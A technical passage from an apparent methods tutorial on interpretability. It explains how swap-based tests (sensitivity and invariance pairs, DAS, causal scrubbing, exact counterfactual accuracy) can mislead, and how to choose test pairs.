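Senthil Kumar warns that circuit size may affect the comparison. Cutting the untrained circuit to the same number of connections as the condensed one left it at chance on the task in two of three runs. In the third run, it still worked and scored 0.845 on the intermediate variable, compared with 0.965 for the condensed circuit, but a gap in a single run is limited evidence. Senthil Kumar also ran a version of the test that swapped everything in the circuit at once, but only as a control. It gave near-perfect scores throughout, for the same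 reason that a whole-state swap does.

Swapping the random heads almost never flips the answer, so a site with no influence scores near 0. Guessing between the two names would score about 0.5, but a swap with no effect leaves the base answer in place, and that answer is always wrong on these pairs. The subject-inhibition heads' score of 0.930 is therefore good evidence that they influence the choice of name. But all the successes are flips between two names, so the score doesn't show that these heads carry only the variable the algorithm assigns to them.

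### Learned swaps that exceed the whole state

A whole-state swap at least transfers only what the network computed on the source. DAS learns which part of the state to transfer, and transferring that part often changes the output more than swapping the whole state does. On CausalGym, which ranks methods by effect size, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a whole-state swap. Researchers have tended to interpret a larger effect as a sign that the method has isolated the variable more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether the extra effect comes from the network or from DAS's training.

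Some simple algebra shows how a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the change in the site's activations from the base to the source, and let w give how much each activation raises the output score, meaning the model's preference for the source's answer over the base's. To a first approximation, copying the whole state raises the score by $w \cdot \Delta$, and swapping only the direction d raises it by

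$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

For a complete set of directions at right angles to each other, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$. So the effect of one direction can exceed the total only if the other directions together lower the score.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two neurons. Changing the input from the base to the source raises the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δ = (1, 0). The score rises by 1 for each unit of either neuron, so w = (1, 1), and copying both neurons raises the score by 1. Swapping only the direction halfway between Δ and w, which is about (0.92, 0.38), raises the first neuron by 0.85 and the second by 0.35, so the score rises by about 1.21. This is more than copying both neurons achieves only because the swap moves the second neuron, which the change of input leaves unchanged.

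The problem is worse if the output depends only on the second neuron (w = (0, 1)). Copying the whole state then does nothing, because that neuron has the same value on both inputs. But swapping the halfway direction, (0.71, 0.71), moves each neuron by 0.5 and raises the score by 0.5. A researcher would see the output move towards the expected answer, even though this site carries none of the effect when the network runs normally. An invariance pair may not expose this, because if neither neuron differs between the two inputs, the swap does nothing, as it should.

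More generally, if θ is the angle between w and Δ, and is less than 90 degrees, the largest effect of a single direction relative to the whole state is

$$\frac{\max_d e(d)}{w \cdot \Delta} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle in the last state before the output was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula gives an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole state.

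Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction could have a measurably larger effect than that, and DAS with its usual training loss found such a direction in 1,096 of them. The median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model.

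Most of this comes from the usual loss, cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer with certainty, so it keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained them to match the effect of the whole state, their effect was typically within about 3% of the whole state's. The exaggerated effect carries over to new pairs, so testing on them doesn't solve the problem. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS still had a larger effect than the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible.

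They compared DAS swaps with copying the whole state at 18,221 places in six small models, where a place is one part of the text at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the text. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

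In the movie review example, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 has 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while swapping only the direction learned by DAS has 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the DAS swap with attention (how much each position reads from the others) fixed at its values from the base run, the effect fell to 9%. So the swap had worked mostly by making later layers attend more to the verb. Across all the places in the six models, fixing attention removed 58% of the total amount by which the effect of DAS exceeded that of copying the whole state, but only about 10% of the total effect of copying the whole state.

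These are differences in the size of an effect, while S counts only whether the output matches the label. The excess often appears in S too. The label for every pair in these experiments is the source's answer, so accuracy is a sensitivity score. DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 places, and its accuracy was also significantly higher at 8,800 of them. The median accuracy was 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for the whole state. Where both score 100%, the excess can't be detected from accuracy.

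Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect at the same site next to every learned effect. The algebra behind this comparison is only approximate, and inside the network it predicts the size of the excess only roughly. An excess also doesn't prove that the learned direction is the wrong one, since the check measures how far the output moves, not which variable the direction holds. In one of the adder's sensitivity pairs, the whole-state swap gives the right answer even though it transfers $S_0$ as well as the carry, so a learned swap can match the whole-state effect exactly and still transfer more than Z.

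## Why is passing the invariance test alone not enough?

A swap that does nothing leaves the base output unchanged. As long as the network answers the base inputs correctly, that output is correct on every invariance pair, so the swap's invariance score is 1.

In the adder, it passes every invariance pair for the carry $C_1$ but fails every sensitivity pair, because changing the carry always changes the correct output.

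| Kind of pair for $C_1$ | Base | Source | Counterfactual label | Output after a swap with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 1 + 1 | 5 + 0 | 0 | **2** |

Ranking sites by invariance alone can put them in the wrong order. In the adder, swapping the whole state transfers the carry but has an I of only 0.6, while a swap that transfers nothing has an I of 1.

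A swap that has no effect can still have a sensitivity score (S) above 0. In the "p and q" task, changing p changes the output only when q is 1. On half of the sensitivity pairs for p, the label is the same as the base output, so a swap with no effect has an S of 0.5. Researchers should therefore calculate S for a swap with no effect before calling a score good.

### How a swap can have no effect

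The simplest case is a site that the rest of the network doesn't use, such as $h_3$, the unused copy of x + y in the small addition network. Its invariance score is 1 for every variable, including x + y and z. By contrast, the neuron $h_2$, which holds z, fails the invariance test for x + y because swapping it changes the sum whenever the two inputs differ in z.

A swap also does nothing if the site has the same activations on both inputs. This happens, for example, when the site is a neuron that is always zero or a text position that the relevant information hasn't reached yet.

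Some swaps move the activations in the right direction but not far enough. Chang and colleagues multiply the difference between the source and base activations by an adjustable strength, and they tried strengths from 0.25 to 8 for the adder. In the rotated "p and q" network, changing p from 0 to 1 at full strength on the base input (0, 1) raises the sum of the two neurons from 0.60 to 1.88, just past the threshold of 1.8. At half strength the sum is only 1.24, and the answer wrongly stays at "false". But on an invariance pair p is the same in both inputs, so there is no difference to multiply, and I is 1 at every strength. Researchers therefore can't use invariance pairs alone to choose the strength.

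Copies of the same information elsewhere in the network can also hide a site's effect. Suppose a network stored the carry in three places and used whichever value at least two of them held. Swapping the value at one site would never change the output, so that site would have an I of 1 and an S of 0, even though it holds the carry.

### Sites that hold only part of the variable

A site that does affect the output can also pass the invariance test for the wrong variable. Let $T$ be the total of the adder's lowest column, $A_0 + B_0$, which is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose a researcher claims that a site holds $T$ when it holds only the carry. Two inputs with the same $T$ also have the same carry, so swapping the site's value between them changes nothing and $I$ is 1.

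Sensitivity pairs show that a site holding only the carry does not hold all of T. With 1 + 1 as the base and 5 + 0 as the source, T changes from 2 to 1 and the counterfactual label is 1, but swapping only the carry gives 0. Swapping only the carry gives the right label only when T changes between 0 and 2, because $S_0$ then stays the same. Over all sensitivity pairs for T, a site that holds only the carry has an S of 0.2. A site that holds only $S_0$ also has an I of 1, but its S is 0.4.

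The same thing happens whenever a site's activations depend only on Z, whatever the dependence is:

$$h = f(Z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(s) = h(b) \ \text{ whenever } \ Z(s) = Z(b)$$

The function f may keep everything about Z, or only part of it. If f is constant, the site holds nothing.

The invariance test becomes easier to pass as the claimed variable becomes more detailed. In the extreme case, a researcher claims that a single neuron represents the entire input. Two inputs then have the same value of the variable only if they are identical. Every invariance pair therefore consists of an input and itself, so every neuron in the network would pass.

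### A sensitivity score of zero in Gemma

In a multiple-choice experiment with Gemma-2-2B, Chang and colleagues found a site where swaps never gave the expected answer. In a typical base prompt, a statement that a banana is yellow is followed by a question about its colour, with red, blue, yellow and green as options A to D. The causal model first computes the position of the right option, here the third, and then outputs the letter at that position. Suppose the source prompt has yellow in second place and labels its options H, T, P and X. Swapping the position variable should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base prompt. Without a swap, the answers are C for the base prompt and T for the source.

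To find sites for the two variables, Chang and colleagues compared the effects of swaps in the causal model with those of swaps in the network. They matched variables to layers by optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Ordinary optimal transport requires every layer to receive a fixed share of the total. There were 26 layers and only two variables, so even layers unrelated to either variable had to be matched with one.

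For each variable, they took the six most strongly matched layers, swapped the whole state at the last token of the prompt, and kept the layer with the highest score. For the position variable, this was layer 6 in all five runs. It scored 0.000 on sensitivity pairs, and the other five layers presumably did no better. A version of optimal transport that can leave layers unmatched selected layer 17 or 19 instead, where the same swap scored between 0.685 and 0.775. So swapping the state at the last token can change the position variable at layers 17 and 19, but not at layer 6.

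Chang and colleagues didn't test layer 6 on invariance pairs, so a high invariance score there is only an inference. A score of zero means the output never matched the label, either because the swap didn't change the answer or because it broke the computation. An unchanged answer seems more likely, because every prompt ends in the same word and, at such an early layer, the state at the last token probably doesn't yet contain the position of the right option. Also, if the swap had made the model choose among the four letters at random, the output would occasionally have matched the label.

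Other near-zero scores are harder to interpret. In one variant, Chang and colleagues searched blocks of neurons in all 26 layers at once and compared effects by size alone. The selected swaps had an average score of 0.0085 over the two variables. Their strength could be as high as 30, so some may have disrupted the network badly enough to fail on invariance pairs as well.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests hypotheses mainly with swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as popular ways to validate causal claims. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example of such a swap. If a component detects whether the input is even, then replacing its activation on one even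 input with its activation on another shouldn't change the output. The two inputs form an invariance pair for the variable "is the input even?"

The full method tests a hypothesis about a whole computation. The researcher writes down which components matter, which feature each one represents, and how they feed into each other. In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, component D combines them to represent whether either is true, and component C and the third number are irrelevant. The researcher may swap A's activation between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) because both first numbers are greater than 3, but may not swap B's because only one of the second numbers is.

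The procedure starts at the output and works backwards.

1. Pick a random reference input from the dataset.
2. For each important component that feeds into the current one, pick another random input on which that component's feature has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the unimportant components that feed into it, pick one random input without any restriction, and take all their activations from that input.
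4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important component, with its newly picked input as the reference, until reaching the network's inputs. Then compute the output from this mixture of activations.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average loss (a measure of the network's errors) with its normal value.

Redwood Research reports the result as the share of performance recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

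$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A result of 100% means that scrubbing didn't change the average loss.

Step 3 makes causal scrubbing stricter than an invariance test of a single site. Suppose the hypothesis for the small addition network is that $h_3$ carries x + y, $h_2$ carries z, and $h_1$ is unimportant. Swapping $h_3$ alone never causes an error. But scrubbing also replaces $h_1$ with its value on a random input, and the network then gives the wrong sum. However, the hypothesis that $h_1$ and $h_3$ both carry x + y passes, even though $h_3$ does nothing. Causal scrubbing never sets an important feature to a new value and checks for a specific new output, so it can't detect that $h_3$ is superfluous.

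Redwood Research wanted a test that follows mechanically from the hypothesis, so that judging an explanation would depend less on the researcher's intuition. They first tried it on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In their hypothesis, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, it recovered 88% of the model's performance. When it specified this for all three heads, recovery fell to 72%, and Redwood concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways.

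They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen the token A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. When they allowed information to flow along several more paths, this rose to 86%.

Causal scrubbing can therefore reject plausible explanations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that don't fully meet the causal scrubbing standard. Even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average.

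Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A few months after publication, a member of the Redwood team wrote in a comment that they didn't know whether such scores meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right but missing minor factors. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later described the negative results as the work's main contribution and said they had led the team to give up interpretability research.

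### False hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing

Redwood Research doesn't claim that causal scrubbing rejects every false hypothesis, and some pass because they allow too few replacements. For example, the hypothesized feature for a component might be a particular first name at three exact positions in a text and a particular last name at three others. Probably only one text in the dataset fits this description, so the component's activation on that text can only be replaced with itself, which changes nothing.

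If two features always occur together in the dataset, they allow exactly the same replacements, so causal scrubbing can't show which of them a component detects. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) finds that causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and a third method each accept some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

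In other cases, the replacements improve the network's performance and so hide a mistake elsewhere. For example, a network may use a rule of thumb that isn't always valid, along with a second circuit that suppresses it. On data where the rule is valid, the second circuit only lowers performance. If a hypothesis leaves out this circuit, scrubbing removes its harmful effect, and the rule seems to explain more of the performance than it does.

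Random errors can have a similar effect. Suppose an output contains noise with variance $\sigma^2$, which is the sum of two halves that are always equal. If a researcher takes the two halves from different random inputs, the variance falls to $\sigma^2/4 + \sigma^2/4 = \sigma^2/2$. The scrubbed network is then more accurate than the real one, and this gain can offset the accuracy lost because the hypothesis omits something important.

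In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) looked for failures of causal scrubbing on small artificial programs, where they knew the correct explanation. The method worked well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. They tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders, and the correct one had a loss of 0. The loss grew as more of the intermediate sums were wrong.

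It did less well when the hypothesis described only what a part of the program computes, not how. For example, a hypothesis that some component sorts a list passes no matter which sorting algorithm the component uses. The hypothesis is true but incomplete, so this isn't exactly a false positive. But *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that a researcher can easily conclude from such a result that the component uses an obvious algorithm.

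Scheurer and colleagues also found false hypotheses that pass because errors cancel. In one example, the input is two bits and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The program outputs the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it outputs the second. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit fixed and takes the first from a random input.

| Input | Correct answer | Program's output | Program's error | Average error after scrubbing |
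|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis passes even though it names the wrong bit.

This program does no better than guessing, but the same thing can happen with a program that does better. For example, a program might add a list of numbers and always give an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the hypothesis is that it has no influence on the program's answer. When scrubbing replaces this number at random, the error falls to 0 a quarter of the time, rises to 4 a quarter of the time, and stays at 2 the rest of the time. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random answers.

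These two failures come from averaging the errors. An invariance score that counts how often the output stays exactly the same would detect them. In both examples, half of the permitted swaps change the program's output, so the score is only 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs for this reason, and say researchers at Redwood had started to do so.

In the comments on their post, one reader suggested comparing the scrubbed and original outputs directly. Another objected that an explanation of why a model performs well shouldn't have to account for random noise that doesn't affect its average performance. The first replied that a circuit with no net effect on one dataset might matter on another. This is a good argument for direct comparison when the aim is to predict behaviour on new data.

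Another suggestion in the discussion was to search for the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. A coauthor of the post agreed that this would avoid the post's cancellation examples. But neither this search nor exact comparison helps when a researcher tests a single site that has no effect, because every permitted swap there leaves every output unchanged.

To catch a site with no effect, a researcher needs swaps that should change the output. A commenter on Redwood's original post asked whether one could make such swaps and check that the behaviour changes. The reply was that this might be a good idea but could push the model so far from its normal states that a correct hypothesis would fail. This concern is reasonable, but it also applies to causal scrubbing, since a single run in the parentheses experiment could combine activations from up to 51 different inputs.

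## How should the pairs be chosen?

The simplest method is to draw pairs of inputs at random and use the causal model to sort them. This can leave very few pairs of one kind. The pairs may also fail to distinguish the variable under test from others that the site could hold instead.

### What random sampling produces

If Z takes the value v on a share $p_v$ of inputs, two inputs drawn independently have different values of Z with probability

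$$P\big(Z(b) \neq Z(s)\big) = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2$$

For a variable with two values, this equals 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

In hierarchical equality with random whole numbers from 1 to 100, W and X match on 1% of inputs, so $Z_{WX}$ differs on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of pairs. A sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about 20 sensitivity pairs. A site that passed 18 of them would have an S of 0.9, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Both equality variables change on only 0.04% of pairs, so the sample would probably contain none.

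The adder is much less extreme. The carry $C_1$ is 1 on a quarter of inputs, so it differs on 37.5% of random pairs, while $C_2$ and $C_3$ differ on about 47% and 49%. A variable with many values has the opposite problem. For example, the identity of the first object in hierarchical equality differs on 99% of random pairs, which leaves very few invariance pairs.

These figures only illustrate what random sampling would do, whereas Chang and colleagues constructed their pairs deliberately. In the adder, for instance, they gave each base input 26 sources, of which 8 each flip one input bit and 18 each change a particular carry.

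A researcher can construct pairs by choosing the values of the variables before the inputs. In hierarchical equality, they could toss a coin for each equality variable in the base and in the source, then pick objects that match those values. Half the pairs would then be sensitivity pairs for $Z_{WX}$ and half would be invariance pairs, and $Z_{YZ}$ would change on half the pairs of each kind. The table compares the scores that different sites would get for $Z_{WX}$ under the two schemes.

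| What the site holds | S, random pairs | I, random pairs | S, coin-toss pairs | I, coin-toss pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_{WX}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The final answer, or both variables | **0.98** | **0.98** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $Z_{YZ}$ | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing the network uses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Collecting more random pairs wouldn't expose a site that holds only the final answer, because its scores would just settle at 0.98.

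### Varying the other variables

Both sets should include pairs in which the other variables change. If no other variable changes in an invariance pair, the pair can't show whether a swap also alters those variables.

The single-bit flips in the adder show how easily this can happen. Six of the eight flips change a bit that the network reads after the first step, so the state at the end of that step is identical in both runs, and swapping any part of it has no effect. Every site in the first state therefore passes the test on these pairs, though they are useful for testing sites in later states. The other two flips change $A_0$ or $B_0$, which always changes the sum bit $S_0$. When they don't change the carry, they can expose a site that holds $S_0$ along with $C_1$.

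Researchers sometimes have a good reason to keep the rest of the input similar. In the two-digit addition task in *MIB*, half of the sources are random sums. The other half closely resemble the base, so that a swap is less likely to have unintended effects. For example, the base 17 + 75 is paired with the source 11 + 71. (Mueller and colleagues say that these sources leave the carry unchanged, but it changes in their example, and they also say that the correct output always changes.) Without its carry, 17 + 75 comes to 82 instead of 92. But 11 + 71 is also 82, so a swap that copied the entire answer would pass, and the random sources are needed to detect this.

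Some variables are correlated because of what they mean. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAVEL* that a city's country determines its continent but not the reverse. Suppose a researcher claims that a site holds the continent, when it actually holds the country and the network derives the continent from that. If the base prompt asks which continent Paris is in and the source is about Tokyo, the swap gives "Asia", the same answer we would expect if the claim were true.

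Berlin is a more useful source because it is on the same continent as Paris but in a different country. If the base prompt asks for Paris's country, swapping a site that holds only the continent should leave the answer at "France", while swapping a site that holds the country changes it to "Germany". The pair can therefore expose a country site mistaken for a continent site, or the reverse.

Even with well-chosen pairs, every site may fail the tests. Huang and colleagues note that a network may not represent two attributes separately. It can also be hard to know what else a change to the input has altered. Kim and Kim (2026) give this warning in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* about a similar pairing of changes used to test how AI systems reason.

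### A multiple-choice example

A sensitivity pair is most informative when its label differs from both the base's output and the source's. A swap with no effect gives the base's output, and a swap that copies everything gives the source's, so neither can pass.

In the adder, about 97% of all sensitivity pairs for $C_1$ have this property. In hierarchical equality, the property requires both equality variables to change, which happens in only about 2% of random sensitivity pairs for $Z_{WX}$. A researcher can therefore rely on random sampling to produce such pairs in the adder but not in hierarchical equality.

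Chang and colleagues' multiple-choice task for Gemma-2-2B shows how to construct such pairs for a language model. In the base prompt, the options for the colour of a banana are A. red, B. blue, C. yellow and D. green. The causal model's two variables are the position of the correct option (3 here) and the letter at that position (C). The source prompt has the same question but puts the colours, the letters, or both in a different order.

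| What changes in the source | Source's options | Source's answer | Label when swapping position | Label when swapping letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | A. green, B. yellow, C. red, D. blue | B | B | B |
| Letters only | H. red, T. blue, P. yellow, X. green | P | C | P |
| Both | H. green, T. yellow, P. red, X. blue | T | **B** | **T** |

If only the positions change between the base and source prompts, yellow moves to second place in the source. Swapping in the source's position makes the causal model choose the second letter in the base prompt, which is B. Swapping in the source's letter also gives B, because B is the source's own answer. An output of B therefore doesn't show whether the site holds the position, the letter or both.

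If only the letters change, yellow is third in both prompts. This is an invariance pair for the position, so swapping the position should leave the answer at C. It is also a sensitivity pair for the letter, so swapping the letter should change the answer to P.

If both the position and the letter change, the expected output is B if the site holds the position and T if it holds the letter. An output of C would mean that the swap had no effect. These pairs can therefore distinguish the two kinds of site, which pairs that change only the positions can't do.

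The sensitivity pairs for the position come from the first and third rows. If a test set contained equal numbers of each, a site that held only the letter would have an S of 0.5 for the position. Chang and colleagues left out of their tests the invariance pairs for the position, which the letters-only sources would have provided.

Invariance pairs for the letter are harder to find, because the letter rarely stays the same. A researcher could make one by labelling the reordered colours F. green, C. yellow, R. red and K. blue. The answer is C in both prompts, but its position changes from third to second. Swapping the letter should leave the answer at C, while swapping a site that holds the position would change it to B.

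No choice of pairs can show that a site holds *only* the letter. Because the letter is the model's answer, the label is always the source's answer, on both invariance and sensitivity pairs. Swapping the whole state close enough to the output also produces that answer, even if it copies other information too.

### Changes that do not reach the output

Sometimes the variable changes but the correct output doesn't. In the "p and q" task, this happens when p changes while q is 0, so a swap that has no effect passes the test on these pairs.

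They can also make a poorly chosen site look better than it is. For example, the rotated "p and q" network of Geiger and colleagues answers "true" when its two neurons add up to more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher claims that the first neuron, $h_1$, represents p. There are eight sensitivity pairs for p. In four of them, q is 0 in the base, and swapping $h_1$ correctly leaves the answer at "false". The table shows the other four.

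| Base (p, q) | Source (p, q) | $h_1 + h_2$ after swapping $h_1$ | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.88 | true | true |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.54 | **false** | true |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.28 | false | false |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.94 | false | false |

S is 0.875 over all eight pairs but only 0.75 on the four where the change affects the output. A swap with no effect scores 0.5 on all eight and 0 on those four. The neuron also passes the invariance test on every pair for p, so that test doesn't reveal the problem either.

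With more inputs, most changes may not affect the output. If the answer is "true" only when ten random bits are all 1, changing one bit affects the answer only when the other nine are 1, which happens on 1 in 512 inputs. A swap with no effect would then have an S of about 0.998.

Researchers should score these pairs separately rather than discard them, because the pairs can still reveal a site that holds more than the intended variable. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p should leave the answer at "false", but swapping a site that holds the final answer makes it "true".

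Huang and colleagues make a similar separation. If a researcher replaces Paris's continent with Tokyo's, the answer should change when the prompt asks for Paris's continent, but not when it asks for Paris's language. They average one score for prompts about the swapped attribute with another for prompts about the other attributes. *MIB* balances the prompts so that half are about the swapped attribute. Both therefore sort pairs by what the prompt asks, not by whether the variable changes. In the adder, hierarchical equality and the multiple-choice task, any change to one of the variables discussed here changes the correct answer, so this separation is unnecessary.

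### Removing inputs that the network gets wrong

Researchers usually keep only pairs on which the network answers both the base and the source correctly. If it gets the source wrong, it may have computed the wrong value of the variable. In that case, the swap copies the wrong value, and a correct hypothesis fails the test. Huang and colleagues also filter pairs this way because they want to explain why models succeed, and to avoid comparing methods on wrong answers, where the methods may be biased in different ways.

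This filter can remove some kinds of pair more often than others. In the multiple-choice task in *MIB*, Gemma-2-2B answered every prompt correctly when only the positions changed, but 70% when only the letters changed and 74% when both did. These rates are approximate because the test set had 50 base prompts, but the filter seems to disproportionately remove the sources that help to separate the two variables.

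Chang and colleagues made three sources for each of 2,000 base prompts, one of each kind, giving 6,000 pairs. They then filtered the pairs one by one. If the rates above held for their prompts, about 2,000 pairs with new positions would remain, compared with 1,400 with new letters and 1,480 with both. A site that held only the letter would then have an S of about 0.57 for the position instead of 0.5. A researcher can avoid this by drawing equal numbers of each kind of pair after filtering.

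Mueller and colleagues instead discard a base prompt and all its sources if the model gets any of them wrong. This keeps the kinds of source balanced, but at the rates above it would remove at least 30% of the base prompts.

Either filter hides what the network does when it fails. Gemma-2-2B answered only 65% of the benchmark's addition problems correctly. If most of its mistakes were on sums with a carry, the filter would remove the inputs on which the model was least likely to use the carry correctly, and a high score would apply only to the easier sums. Researchers should therefore report how many pairs of each kind they removed. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the benchmark could be extended to explain failures as well.

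### Splitting the data and tuning the swap

Methods such as DAS learn a swap from one set of pairs, and researchers often use a second set to choose settings such as the layer. The final scores should come from a third set. If the researcher divides the pairs at random, the same base input can appear in all three sets, paired with different sources, and a swap that has overfit to those inputs will score too well. It is safer to divide the base inputs first and then form the pairs.

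Chang and colleagues split the adder's base inputs into 128 for fitting, 64 for choosing settings and 64 for testing. The sources still overlap with the other sets, which is unavoidable when sources come from flipping single bits, because repeated flips can turn any of the 256 inputs into any other.

In language tasks, a researcher also has to decide what should be new in the test set. Huang and colleagues provide one split that tests new entities, such as cities, with the same prompt templates, and another that tests new templates with the same entities. A swap that works for new cities might still depend on the prompt's wording, which the second split tests.

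A researcher should also use both kinds of pair to choose the settings. For hierarchical equality, Chang and colleagues chose settings on 1,000 pairs, half of which changed only $Z_{WX}$ and half only $Z_{YZ}$. Each half therefore provides the sensitivity pairs for one variable and the invariance pairs for the other. In a test for $Z_{WX}$, a site that holds $Z_{WX}$ gets every pair right. A site that holds the final answer gets half of them right, as does a swap with no effect. A site that holds $Z_{YZ}$ gets none right.

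In the multiple-choice task, settings were chosen on sensitivity pairs alone, so a swap was not penalised for changing an answer that should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues developed a version of DAS that learns its subspace by training on sensitivity and invariance at once, which goes further than using both to choose settings. The training aims for a swap that changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others alone.

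Even with careful choices, the scores depend on which pairs are used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that a component's measured effect depends on how the researcher samples both inputs, so it isn't a fixed property of the component. They recommend resampling the data many times and reporting how much the results vary. For S and I, it makes sense to resample base inputs, keeping each one together with all its pairs. The adder's 1,664 test pairs share only 64 base inputs, so treating the pairs as independent would make the scores look more precise than they are.

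### Variables that are always equal

If two variables, Z and Z′, are equal on every available input and the rest of the causal model uses them in the same way, no choice of pairs can separate them. Any pair that changes one also changes the other, so both have the same sensitivity pairs, invariance pairs and labels. Each site therefore gets the same scores for Z as for Z′.

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, uses this situation to criticise causal abstraction. To see the problem in a swap test, suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are both 0 or both 1 throughout the data. One neuron copies $x_1$, and the network outputs that neuron's value. A researcher who claims that the neuron represents $x_2$ will find that S and I are both 1. But on the new input (0, 1), the network outputs 0, while the claim implies that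 it should output 1.

The tests have still found the right neuron, but the researcher is wrong about what it represents. If another neuron held $x_2$ and the network ignored it, swapping that neuron would have no effect and its S would be 0.

One could reply that the claim is correct for the inputs it covers, since both descriptions predict the same outputs there. The post's author rejects this because the aim is to understand the mechanism, and the network never uses $x_2$. In the comments, one reader pointed out that causal models always need assumptions about the inputs. For any finite set of inputs, one can construct a network that fits a causal model on all of them but not on the next input. Another reader suggested adding the condition $x_1 = x_2$ to the claim. The author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good account of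 the mechanism.

Stating the condition is sensible, but looking for an input that breaks it is better. Researchers can often run a network on inputs that never occur in the data, such as (0, 1) in this example. In English, nouns usually change form in the plural, but "sheep" can be singular or plural, so a phrase such as "these sheep" separates grammatical number from the form of the noun.

Some variables are equal by definition. In the adder, the carry $C_1$ is 1 exactly when $A_0$ and $B_0$ are both 1, so "there is a carry" and "both lowest bits are 1" describe the same variable. No input could separate them, and the researcher doesn't need to find one that does.

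## How does exact counterfactual accuracy summarise the two tests?

Exact counterfactual accuracy, or A, is the share of all pairs, of both kinds together, on which the network's whole output after the swap equals the counterfactual label:

$$A = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(b,s) = y^{*}(b,s)\big]$$

Exact counterfactual accuracy is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with equality as the rule for agreement. Papers usually call the measure IIA and pick a rule that suits the task, so readers have to look up how strict the rule was. Even the formula may not show this. *MIB* defines IIA with an equals sign, but its scoring procedure accepts some answers that aren't equal to the label, according to Chang and colleagues.

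### What exact matching excludes

Exact matching counts a partly correct output as wrong. In the adder, a swap fails even if four of the five output bits are correct. The table shows how much higher two bad swaps for the carry $C_1$ would score, over all possible pairs, if a researcher counted the share of correct bits instead.

| Swap | S, exact | S, share of bits | I, exact | I, share of bits |
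|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0.33 | **0.87** | 0.60 | **0.92** |
| No effect | 0 | **0.63** | 1 | 1 |

The whole-state swap can only get the lowest bit wrong, so at least four of the five bits are always right. On a sensitivity pair, a swap with no effect always gets $S_1$ wrong, and sometimes the bits above it, but it still gets 3.125 of the five bits right on average.

Exact matching also ignores changes in the model's preferences that don't change its answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is its answer. Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 logits, and a successful swap should make it prefer "John" by 3. If the swap only reduces the preference for "Mary" to 1 logit, it has made a third of the intended change, but the answer is still "Mary", so the pair counts as a failure. A site with a consistent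 but weak effect can therefore have the same S as a site with no effect.

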